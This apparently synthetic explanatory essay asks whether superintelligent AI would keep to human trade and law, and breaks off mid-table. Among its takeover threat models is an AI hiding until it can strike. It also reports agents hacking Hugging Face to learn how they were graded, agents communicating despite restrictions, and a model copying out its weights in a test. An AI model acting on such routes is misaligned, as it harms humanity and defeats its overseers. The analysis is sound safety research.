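# Must powerful AI systems work within human economies and institutions?

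## The objection and the reply

AI systems today get things done largely through integration, which means getting what one wants through human markets, laws and organisations, by buying, selling, hiring, contracting and obeying rules. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself with tools such as software, payments and messages, rents computing power from a company, pays through a bank and writes to people who may say no. Researchers disagree about whether far more capable systems would have to keep working this way.

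The disagreement mostly concerns superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It matters most for a misaligned system, one with goals its developers or the public did not intend. If even a misaligned superintelligence had to buy resources, hire workers and obey the law like everyone else, people would keep some control over it before solving the problem of giving it the right goals.

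In July 2015, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, addressed this dispute in *Four Background Claims*. He set out four premises behind MIRI's work: humans have a general ability to solve problems; AI systems could become much more intelligent than humans; the decisions of such systems will shape the future; and those systems will not be beneficial by default. He gave an objection to each premise and a short reply. The objection to the third is that the world is too competitive for any AI system to out-compete humanity as a whole, however intelligent it became, so "machines would have to work with us and integrate into our economy".

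Soares did not attribute this view to anyone. Part of the disagreement is older. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson, who expects markets and institutions to keep constraining AI, debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether AI systems could improve themselves very quickly. They later collected the exchange as a book. The objection gets its force from the phrase "humanity as a whole". A machine might outdo any single chemist, general or trader and still face billions of people who already own the mines, the power stations and the armies.

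### The stamp collector

Soares concedes that an AI system built to collect stamps would at first have strong reasons to integrate. Stamps cost money, so it would probably start by getting some money and buying them. This could change if the system gained a large technological or strategic lead. In Soares's deliberately extreme version, it develops nanomachines, which are molecule-sized machines, and turns as much matter as it can into stamps, regardless of whether the matter came from dirt, money or people. Its goal is still to collect stamps, but it no longer has a reason to buy them because it can make them out of anything.

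The machine in the example need not be greedy or malicious. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an essay written mainly by Rob Bensinger, calls a system "goal-oriented" if it persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. The essay cites the chess program Stockfish, which takes pieces because doing so helps it win.

The stamp example illustrates a general condition. A selfish actor takes part in the economy only while it gains more from trade than it would net by taking the resources. It trades while *T* > *G* − *C*, where *T* is what it gets by trading, *G* is what it could seize, and *C* is the total downside of seizing it, including the effort, the trade lost afterwards and any punishment. Suppose a system can either buy 1,000 stamps or raid a warehouse holding 5,000, and ends up with nothing if the raid fails. If the raid has a one-in-ten chance of success, it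 is worth 500 stamps on average, so the system buys. With an even chance, it is worth 2,500, so the system raids. The system switches to raiding once the chance of success passes one in five, even if its goal and the law against raiding warehouses stay the same.

People on both sides can accept this condition. Someone who holds the objection only has to add that trading with humanity will always be worth a lot, or that robbing it will always bring heavy losses. The question is then whether an AI system could gain a large enough lead to make robbing humanity better for it than trading. Soares called this the most uncertain of his four claims, but still expected the answer to be a clear "yes".

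He gave reasons for that answer but no estimate. In conflicts between humans, the technologically superior group has often ended up dominating the other. Many inventions seem possible that nobody has made. People coordinate slowly and poorly compared with what distributed software could achieve. A machine that did science faster or better than people might therefore pull ahead quickly, for its own benefit or its operators', particularly if it could also manipulate people, acquire hardware, copy itself or improve its own software. These are fair reasons to take the possibility seriously, but they do not establish how big a lead would be enough or how long a system would need to build one. The historical reason is also weaker than it looks, because the victorious groups had their own food, weapons and labour, while an AI system would begin by relying on other people's.

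### Decisive advantage and steering the future

A lead of this size is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology or position large enough to prevail over all opposition; Bostrom defines it in terms of complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, adds that the advantage is relative to circumstances, so a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. It also notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, since whoever dominates may also have to be safe from every later attack.

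An AI system could therefore do catastrophic damage without a decisive strategic advantage. It could also stop trading for some things long before it had one, because Soares's condition applies to each deal separately. For example, a system might steal computing time but pay for electricity, because electricity is harder to steal.

The third claim does not imply a war either. An agent steers the future if its decisions largely determine long-run outcomes, whether or not anyone is harmed or any government falls. Bostrom compares this to the situation of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Humans gained that influence without having to defeat gorillas in battle, and gorillas still exist. Soares wrote that superintelligent machines would probably determine much of the future "for good or ill", which includes the possibility that a machine uses its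 position kindly.

Even if the objection is correct and every AI system must work within human economies and institutions, a system could still earn its money lawfully, come to manage most large firms and advise most governments, and so decide most of what happens without ever breaking a contract. This weakens the objection, which would rule out an AI system seizing control but not gaining it lawfully.

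### Three meanings of "must"

People who say that an AI system "must" integrate can mean that it physically needs people, that it gains more by trading than by taking what it wants, or that people can punish it for breaking rules. Different events would make each of these claims false.

AI systems physically need chips, electricity and repairs, all of which depend on human labour. An AI system's dependence is the share of its output that it would lose without human labour, institutions and infrastructure, and its independence is the remainder. Dependence reaches zero with self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that, with their machines, could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if no humans were left. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, one speaker says that AI systems would apparently need to be self-sufficient to carry out the full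 extinction of humanity, and expects self-sufficiency to come fairly late. The same speaker thinks weaker milestones will matter more for policy. These concern how many people a given population of AI systems needs, and whether those people need their own expertise or could follow the AI's directions.

The weaker milestones count because a system can need people without having to bargain with them. Mine owners need miners, but have sometimes enslaved them instead of paying them. Physical need pushes a system towards integration only where people have leverage, the power to withhold something the other side needs or to impose a consequence that matters to it. A thousand technicians have leverage if they could walk out together, but may have very little if each follows instructions without knowing what the overall work is for.

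The claim that trade is the better option usually rests on comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that even a party who is better at producing everything gains by trading with a weaker one. In an example Yudkowsky gave in 2024, Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for each of those batches. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. Suppose instead that Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both end up with the same food as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so trade saves labour even for the more productive country.

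The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that a party's outside option, meaning what it would get if it stopped cooperating, is to be left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo's model assumes each party owns itself and can decline to deal. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, the dictator would still divide the work between the two countries efficiently, but whether the Portuguese did well would depend on what the dictator wanted.

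In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky objects that the model assumes everyone stays alive, even though keeping a worker alive uses resources that may be worth more elsewhere. Once cars arrived, some horses were sent to the glue factory because their work no longer paid for their hay. Europeans took land from Native Americans when the land was worth more to them than trade with its inhabitants. MIRI similarly concludes that the principle breaks down when one partner has more to gain from overpowering the other than from voluntary trade.

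Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that encloses the Sun to collect its energy, and estimates that leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that energy. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault still won't give a stranger $77 for nothing, or pay that much for a biscuit someone else sells for less. This is right for a system that doesn't care about people at all, but the fraction is so small that a system would need to care very little to leave the gap. Yudkowsky concedes that Arnault could easily spend the money "if he wanted to". Weakness alone also doesn't make people useless as trading partners, because seizing their goods doesn't provide the skill that made them. Trade stops being the better choice only when people's land, energy and materials are worth more to the system,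 after subtracting what it uses to take them, than anything people would make with them. Using a formal model in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) finds that even an acquisitive superintelligence would refrain from taking everything under fairly weak conditions.

A sanction is a penalty for breaking rules, such as a fine, a cut in computing power or a shutdown, and it can keep a system honest even where the system would otherwise gain from theft. People have to notice the breach, trace it to the right system and be able to carry out the penalty, which must deprive the system of something it is trying to get or keep. If a system expects to be shut down whatever it does, the threat of shutdown gives it no reason to behave. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue, with game-theoretic models, that present law leaves humans and misaligned AI systems in something close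 to this position. They call it a prisoner's dilemma because each side does best by permanently disempowering the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did so.

An AI system might also obey the law because it finds law useful. The abstract of a 2024 lecture at the University of Oxford, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, casts doubt on that. Rules help people because people have limited memories, play favourites and struggle to coordinate in large numbers, so agents without those limitations have less reason to value being governed by rules.

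Need, profit and fear of punishment can each stop binding a system while the others still hold. A self-sufficient system might go on trading because war is expensive, and a system that no court could reach might still need its technicians. The reply therefore needs more support than the stamp example suggests, because a system would leave the human economy altogether only if all three bonds had failed at the same time. The objection is that this will never happen, and showing that a bond lasts twenty years does not establish that.

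### Persuasion, invention and speed

How might the bonds break? The abilities that Soares listed in 2015 suggest three routes.

The system would have to persuade the people who can withhold something it needs or act against it, such as the owners of a chip factory or the operators who can switch it off. It would not have to persuade the public, but it would have to keep these people persuaded for as long as it relied on them, even while colleagues, competitors and perhaps other AI systems argued the opposite. If it succeeded, it would avoid sanctions and might secure labour on its own terms, but it would depend on that labour as much as before.

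An AI system might end its dependence on people by inventing substitutes for what they supply. The substitutes would have to be cheaper than paying people, or the system would have no reason to switch. MIRI suggests that an AI would not employ human scientists when it could build more computing clusters and run more copies of itself. That example covers only intellectual work. People or machines must still dig the ore, make the chips and repair the cooling pumps, and if one of these tasks goes undone, the others can stop too.

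Speed would matter here only if it let a system finish an irreversible step before people could notice, agree on a response and carry it out. MIRI's essay imagines, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, which comes to roughly two hundred years of work every week. MIRI acknowledges that faster thinking would not speed up every step, just as a car a hundred times faster would not get the groceries home a hundred times sooner, because traffic and the time in the shop stay the same. It replies that a fast thinker would plan more, test less, and favour very small machines or engineered microbes that can run experiments quickly. That may shorten the delays, but MIRI does not estimate how much delay would remain.

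A system has to act before people can react, so it can also gain by delaying their reaction. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it can strike decisively. Slow diffusion, meaning the gradual spread of a technology through firms, professions and public bodies after its invention, limits how much a clever system controls. But once AI runs through the whole economy, people hesitate to switch it off because doing so would be disruptive.

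### The 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make a much stronger claim than the post from ten years earlier. They write that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They also argue that a superintelligence would easily win a conflict with humanity.

The fifth chapter considers whether people would still be valuable as trading partners. Its online resources argue mainly that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. The next chapter, "We'd Lose", asks among other things whether a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage. Another online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, says such an AI would not make the clumsy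 mistake that lets people shut it down at the last second.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* treats law separately. It considers it a hard call whether one AI would dominate or several would coexist. It argues that several might well respect property among themselves without extending the arrangement to people, much as nobody considers a farmer a thief for collecting eggs from the hens. It then imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and predicts that the humans will soon hold nearly all the power, even if the date of the revolution can't be known. The analogy is better at showing where such a city ends up than how it gets there, because people, unlike mice, start out able to read a contract, notice a fraud or pull out a plug.

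The careers charity 80,000 Hours noted in *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) that the book became a bestseller and also drew many negative reviews. The critiques on the charity's reading list include *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Much of the controversy is over the claim about extinction, which depends on premises about an AI's goals that Soares's third claim doesn't need. A reader who thinks the book is badly overstated can still believe that a capable enough system would stop working within human economies and institutions.

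## Arguments that law, trade and slow adoption would bind a capable AI

Several people hold something like the objection Soares described, for different reasons. Robin Hanson trusts law and an economy in which everyone's growth depends on others, while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to how slowly organisations adopt new tools. Their arguments do not depend on AI systems caring about people.

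### Peace without shared values

Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that an AI system could be disastrous without being hostile. Chalmers argued that if it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run. Hanson calls this an old fear of foreigners. He argues that our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people who looked, talked and acted like them, but that people have since developed trade, contract, law and treaties, which work between parties who have little in common. Each side needs to know what behaviour to expect from the other, and they need some way to translate, but they need not share values.

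Hanson grants that rich newcomers might outbid everyone else for scarce things such as houses with a sea view, but argues that for most purposes people care about how much they can buy, not how much others can. Hanson also accepts that horses did far worse than this when cars arrived, but says that people, unlike horses, can save. Wages are now far above subsistence and interest rates have long been high, so modest savings could support many descendants. Money doubles in about 14 years at 5 per cent a year, and would double in under four if AI sped up the economy enough to raise returns to 20 per cent.

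Hanson acknowledges that the savings are worth something only if property stays secure, so the remaining fear is war and theft. People have greatly reduced both over the last few centuries, which he attributes to better ways of making commitments and monitoring important acts rather than to growing affection between distant nations. He recommends that people and AI systems live among each other under the same institutions, so that many alliances include members of both groups.

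Hanson also doubts that one system could outgrow the rest, because what anyone can make depends on the price of inputs, and therefore on the whole world economy. A system that designs better systems still has to get chips, power and tools. To outgrow everyone else, a project would need a method that was far faster than earlier ones, worked across a very wide range of tasks and stayed secret for a long time. Hanson considers each of these rare and puts the chance of this happening well below one per cent. However, the conditions are not independent. A method that automated research might well be both much faster and widely applicable, so the combination is more likely than the product of the three separate chances.

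The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers Hanson in the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work). He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that developers will train AI systems to fit into the human economy to the claim that the systems will have human-like values. His stronger criticism is that Hanson takes for granted that legal and social incentives will keep protecting people from murder and violent disempowerment even if AI systems hold most of the hard power.

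Contracts between strangers hold because the police, and ultimately an army, can enforce court judgments. If AI systems ran the drones, data centres and payment networks, a judgment against one of them would take effect only if others enforced it, which they might do if they were in conflict with each other. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that smart people could in principle defeat everyone else, but have never tried because they do not see themselves as one group and would gain little from such an alliance. AI systems might be just as divided. Another commenter replies that the result may look much the same to humans unless many of the systems are robustly aligned. Rival AI systems could each still take resources from humans.

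Law could still bind a capable AI despite Carlsmith's question. AI systems will start out inside existing institutions with little hard power, so legal protections will be in place before the balance of power shifts, and people will have some time to decide who enforces them. But Hanson's examples come from societies in which no group could both overpower all the others and do without them, so they cannot show how law would work once such a group exists.

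### Getting rich lawfully

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argues that even a powerful misaligned AI system might prefer to obey the law. An AI system may do what someone wants because it shares their goals or because they pay it. A system that cared only about paperclips could take a job, do it well and spend its wages on paperclips. If it were far more skilled than people, it would earn more. A takeover could fail and leave the system destroyed or punished. Each ally it recruited would make exposure more likely, and the fighting would destroy things that the winner wanted to own.

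Barnett also argues that AI systems would have a reason to protect people who have nothing left to sell, because every generation of AI systems will itself become obsolete. A system that expects to be replaced has an interest in opposing any rule that lets productive agents rob obsolete ones, much as workers who expect to retire have an interest in protecting pensions.

Humans would have little control in this peaceful future. Barnett expects people to become economically obsolete and to live on investments and public welfare, in what he calls a comfortable retirement. Wealth and political influence would pass mostly to artificial minds and to humans who had upgraded their own minds. AI systems would enforce laws that descended from ours but looked very different. His argument therefore supports the claim that a misaligned system need not rob anyone to get what it wants, but not the broader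 claim that AI systems must obey human-run institutions indefinitely.

People without investments would need to earn a living, and here defenders of the objection sometimes turn to comparative advantage. The principle guarantees that the weaker party has something worth selling, but it does not guarantee a price that the weaker party can live on. Suppose an AI-run machine and a person can each spend a day either writing software or repairing equipment:

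| | Software modules per day | Repairs per day |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run machine | 100 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The machine is better at both repairs and writing software. But in the time it takes to do one repair, it could write five modules, while the person could write only half a module in the time they take to do one. The person should therefore do repairs and the machine should write software, and both sides gain if each repair trades for between half a module and five modules.

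Now suppose anyone can rent another machine for $50 a day. A machine could do the person's two repairs in a tenth of a day, which costs $5, so nobody will pay the person more than $5 for a day's work. If food and shelter cost $20 a day, the person cannot survive on the wage, even though both sides gain from every trade.

The wage depends on how scarce the machines are. If they rented for $500 a day, the person could earn up to $50. Barnett suggests that wages could stay high if AI labour were harder to multiply than ordinary capital, for instance because governments required permits for new systems. Someone would have to enforce those permits, though, which raises Carlsmith's question again. Barnett also thinks a very large economy might spend enough on human-made goods to support people, as shoppers now buy novelty items from the Amish.

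Yudkowsky estimates that keeping eight billion people alive takes about 800 gigawatts, at about 100 watts per person, which is a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. He thinks it would be rather odd if people could earn even that much by trade alone. In the example above, the person's $20 pays for land and power that machines can use too. If machines earn more from a field than a farmer does, the rent rises and food becomes more expensive while the wage stays at $5. This is Hanson's sea-view problem with food as the scarce good.

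Yudkowsky's argument refutes the idea that people could always live by selling their labour. It doesn't apply to people who own land, unless AI systems also stop respecting ownership. Critics of Barnett argue that they would, because if AI systems produced nearly everything while people collected rents and taxes, the systems could all gain by agreeing to stop paying. Barnett doubts that AI systems would unite against people in this way. More capable systems cost more to run, so he expects many cheaper ones of roughly human ability to work alongside them, and a future conflict might set workers against owners, with AI systems on both sides.

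The critics reply that software able to copy itself and share what it has learned may coordinate much better than people do. Barnett's pension argument would also weaken if progress eventually levelled off. It assumes that systems protect obsolete ones because they expect to become obsolete themselves, and the newest systems would no longer expect that.

### Slow adoption and capability without power

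Narayanan and Kapoor make a case that doesn't depend on what an AI system would prefer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet and reject treating it as a separate, highly autonomous species. They expect its effects to be profound but slow.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the argument that a long chain of causes separates a gain in capability from its effects on society. Developers have to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws often have to change before it makes much difference. Each step can happen only so fast. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it. Benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, so people have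 many chances to shape them.

On this view, capability is not the same as power, because many limits on an AI system lie outside it and it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A better algorithm does not give a system permission to treat patients or a factory to run. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that AI systems improving themselves would lead to superintelligence. They add that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, since it does not depend on progress stalling. This protects the argument from surprises about what AI can do, but it also means that only evidence about deployment can test it.

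But an AI agent acting for itself does not need customers. A hospital may take ten years to let software prescribe drugs, but an agent needs only an unpatched server to break into the hospital's computers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also for the Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that human attackers can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders.

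Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly hopeful about that balance. Automated tools have found software flaws better than unaided people for years, and they became core tools for defenders, who have deeper access than attackers to the systems they are testing. A biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and governments can guard these, for instance by screening orders to synthetic biology firms. These limits lie outside the AI, but people have to build and maintain them, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the US government's record on this underwhelming.

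Several incidents in 2026 tested the claim that risks arise when AI systems are deployed. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discuss agents that caused trouble while their developers were still evaluating them, before any hospital, bank or ministry had to adopt them. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded in an evaluation. Others used an old wiki site to communicate with one another despite restrictions.

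Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their view in response. They say they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. In 2025 they had written that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They now call control an unsolved problem and say people will keep up with it only if they invest enough.

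They maintain that much of the original view has held up. The agents' behaviour became widely known while they were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. The public reaction was fierce even though the damage was relatively small. This is reasonable evidence that warnings can come early. It is weaker evidence about agents that hide well enough to avoid discovery, because undiscovered incidents are missing from the record.

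Slow adoption therefore limits some aims much more than others. An agent might steal passwords or computing time in an afternoon. A system that tried to do without people would also need to run things like copper mines, which it could not do until the mines had machines it could direct. At present, human firms decide when to install those machines.

### Dependence on human society

In *Against Coercion* (2026), Maria Sekatskaya, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum and the University of Cologne, makes this dependence central to her case for peace. She describes current alignment methods as a threat by developers to retrain or delete an AI system unless it adopts their values. The threat works only if the system acts to preserve itself and people keep a permanent advantage over it in information and physical power.

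Sekatskaya believes that current models already meet the first condition. She cites an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus. In one setting, the model tried to copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, 35 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent in a baseline without information about the new training. The researchers gave it the opportunity, so the result shows how the model behaved in a test, not that it was planning an escape. Sekatskaya expects the second condition to fail because nobody can anticipate a faster and more intelligent opponent forever.

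She would replace the threat with a social contract that gives AI systems legal rights, including a right not to be deleted. She expects them to keep it partly because digital minds, she writes, depend on human society for power grids, supply chains and legal institutions, and so have a stake in human stability. A war would disrupt the factories and power stations they need. She also expects there to be many AI systems, which would join people in stopping any one that tried to take over.

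AI systems plainly do need people at present, as this argument assumes. The usual reply is that the need may be temporary, and Sekatskaya concedes that an advanced system "might eventually automate all physical operations" with robots. She answers that a system with secure rights would still have no good reason to risk a war. That may be right for a system with modest aims, but one that wanted more than the contract allowed might keep its word only while it needed human-run power stations.

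Sekatskaya's argument is also in tension with her claim that people cannot keep a physical advantage over AI systems. If AI systems need people to keep the grid running, that dependence gives people such an advantage. By her own claim it cannot last, yet it was meant to help hold the contract together. She would then have to rely on the AI systems' own values and on their policing of one another, which is close to Barnett's conclusion.

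Needing human society also does not mean needing every human. A system that relies on a power grid needs engineers and the people who train, feed and supply them. That could be a very large number of people but still a minority of humanity.

### Losing control through integration

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control through integration itself, which everyone cited so far has treated as the reasonably safe outcome. This could happen without any rebellion or broken law. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote, buy and protest, and partly because these systems cannot run without human participation. If AI takes over that participation, the systems no longer need people, and voting, buying and protesting have less influence on them.

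Firms pay wages because they need workers, and they make what people want because people spend those wages. As AI systems do more of the work and make more of the decisions about buying and investing, people earn and spend a smaller share of the money. Firms then produce for whoever is spending. A firm that keeps people on out of loyalty risks losing its customers to a cheaper competitor, so even managers who dislike the trend may go along with it.

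Culture has always needed human minds to create ideas and pass them on. This gave people some protection, because a custom that ruined everyone who followed it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write stories, recommend them and keep people company. If they also become a large part of the audience, ideas can spread even if they do nothing for people or harm them.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives people leverage even where elections are weak. Suppose a government gets $70 of every $100 in revenue from taxes on wages. A strike that halves the national payroll costs it $35. If automation cuts wage taxes to $5 of every $100, the same strike costs $2.50, and the government can more easily ignore it. Automated police would also remove the risk that officers refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

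Changes in one area can speed up changes in others. Companies that profit from automation can fund political campaigns and shape what people read, which can lead to laws that favor them and allow more automation. This can happen even if none of the AI systems is misaligned in the ordinary sense, since each could be doing exactly what its owner asked.

The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe may be part of this process. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that AI agents are currently much more capable than they are reliable, and that this gap protects people from a sudden takeover. But people will mostly close the gap by rebuilding human work around AI, which worries Skorburg more than a revolt does. The driverless taxi company Waymo spent over a decade developing its cars before it opened a fully driverless service to the public, and it began on well-marked suburban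 roads in sunny weather. By June 2026 its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. The slow introduction made the service safer, but it still led to taxis that need no driver.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out the economic part as a chain of events in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford basic needs. The paper concludes that much of the remedy would have to come from managing how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. A government could meet those needs by taxing AI firms and paying everyone an income. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that remedy is less secure, because the government would no longer depend on the people it was paying.

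*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people steadily lose power. This is a weakness because each step gives somebody a reason to interrupt the process. Workers who lose their jobs can still vote, firms suffer when their customers have no wages, and a frightened government can tax data centres or stop new ones. Someone who expects permanent disempowerment has to show that human leverage would shrink and also explain why these reactions would fail or come too late.

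If AI systems really served their users, people could also ask them for help in keeping power. That help would be useful, but it would not remove competitive pressure. A company's AI adviser might correctly warn that replacing the whole workforce would be bad for society, but that the company would go bankrupt if it delayed.

Barnett and Kulveit's group describe fairly similar futures, in which people live on property and public payments in a world that AI systems largely run. Barnett expects the payments to continue because stable rules are valuable to everyone, including the AI systems. Kulveit's group suspects that the rules have favoured people because people were useful. Informal argument cannot settle this, because both influences are real and the answer depends on how strong each one is. If people owned 2 per cent of the world's wealth, taking it might not be worth unsettling every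 contract. The incentive would be much greater if they owned 60 per cent.

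## Game-theory models of trading, taking and dependence

Several researchers have modeled the choice between trading and taking as a game to try to work out how strong each influence would have to be. A game consists of players, the moves open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. An equilibrium is a combination in which no player would do better by changing only its own move. Because the researchers choose the payoffs, these models can show which assumptions lead to trading and which lead to taking, but they can't predict what a real AI system will do.

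### Taking less than everything

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, wrote his model in 2025 and revised it in June 2026. In it, a superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc, and people own the zinc. Thompson works through four cases, each meant to leave people in a weaker position than the one before.

He first assumes that people can still punish theft. The AI either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people decide whether to pay for a sanction. The AI does best from unpunished theft, less well from buying and worst from punished theft. Suppose a theft costs people $100 million. If recovering the zinc and punishing the AI costs $60 million, they will do it, and the AI foresees this and buys. If it costs $150 million, they won't, so the AI steals. Even a harsh penalty therefore fails to deter theft if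 people would rather not impose it. But this game has only one round, whereas a real government may punish one theft at a loss to discourage later ones.

Next, Thompson makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals, each controlling its own area. People can move part of their production to a rival that would take less from them. In every period, the local AI can steal everything or skim off an amount small enough that people will stay. If it ever steals everything, people start leaving and never come back. An AI that cares enough about its later income will skim. This protection fails if the AIs collude, and it does little for people whose living depends on something they can't move, such as a farm or a copper mine.

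The third case has a single dominant AI and nowhere to flee. Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, that a ruler who expects to live off his subjects for a long time has an interest in keeping them productive. The AI can therefore tax people, taking a good deal but leaving them enough to make further work worthwhile. Four quantities decide whether it does:

- *S* is what the AI gets in the period when it seizes everything.
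- *T* is what it gets in each period by taxing.
- *s* is what it gets in each period after a seizure, when people have less reason or ability to produce.
- *δ* is the AI's patience, meaning how much a payoff in the next period is worth to it compared with the same payoff now. It lies between 0 and 1.

Taxing for ever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*) to the AI, and seizing everything is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives Thompson's condition for taxing:

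*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The left-hand side is the discounted value of the future output the AI would lose by seizing, and the right-hand side is what it gives up now by taxing instead.

Suppose *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10. Taxing gives the AI 60 less now than seizing would, and *S* − *s* is 90, so it taxes if *δ* is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. At *δ* = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and seizing is worth 190, so the AI taxes. At *δ* = 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and seizing is worth 110, so the AI seizes everything.

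Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software has no natural lifespan and can keep backups. But a system that expected a newer one to replace it next year would still have good reason to seize what it could now. Thompson also warns developers against building short-sighted AI in the hope that it will seek less power, because such an AI would be more likely to plunder if it became powerful anyway.

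If *s* is 50 and the other numbers stay the same, the condition requires *δ* to be at least 60/50, or 1.2, which is impossible. This calculation is not Thompson's, and it breaks his assumption that *T* is larger than *s*. The AI would get 100 in the first period and 50 in every later one, compared with 40 from taxing, so seizing is better in every period, however patient the AI is. Thompson's result therefore assumes that the AI can't use the seized resources well without people. That assumption is reasonable if the mines stop when the miners lose everything, but not if the AI has machines that can run them.

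Even when the condition holds, it doesn't lead to integration. Once people can't impose sanctions, the AI in these cases never buys anything, because it gains more by taking part of the output than by trading. Thompson accepts that his reasoning also covers slavery. A patient slave-owner would feed, heal and educate its workers if that raised the value of what it could extract from them. He presents this incentive as a protection against gratuitous cruelty. It may be one, but it doesn't require an AI to work with people and obey their laws.

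In the last case, the AI has only one chance to steal, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. It has no future income to protect, so it would take any surplus it found. People respond by producing only enough to live on. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance, and people then produce the zinc to settle the debt. Thompson adapts this case from a study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. The AI pays if *βE* ≥ *I*, where *E* is the value of the zinc it buys, *I* is what it would get by ignoring people and *β* measures its patience between payment and delivery. With *E* = 60 and *I* = 30, it pays if *β* is at least 0.5 and otherwise ignores people.

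Thompson calls this the bleakest scenario, yet people whom the AI pays in advance get the highest payoff available to them, which is better than being taxed. This works only for things people have yet to make, because they can't withhold land, sunlight or ore already in the ground. They must also be able to hold out at subsistence, and the AI must be unable to force them to work.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people can't impose sanctions, people can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. But the example with *s* = 50 shows that a patient AI would also take everything if it did well enough without people. Thompson considers self-sufficient AI separately, arguing that it would have little reason to steal and that people could pay it to limit pollution or other harm. But they would need to pay with something it wanted, and an AI with no use for human labour might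 still want the land people live on.

### Contracts and property for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a legal change that would make trade the better choice for both humans and AI systems. They consider misaligned systems of roughly human ability, which can do serious harm but can't be sure of winning a conflict. Under present law, a company owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it. If the system shares 40 per cent of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the company has a strong incentive to switch, and the system has an equally strong incentive to prevent it.

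Salib and Goldstein give the conflict these payoffs:

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

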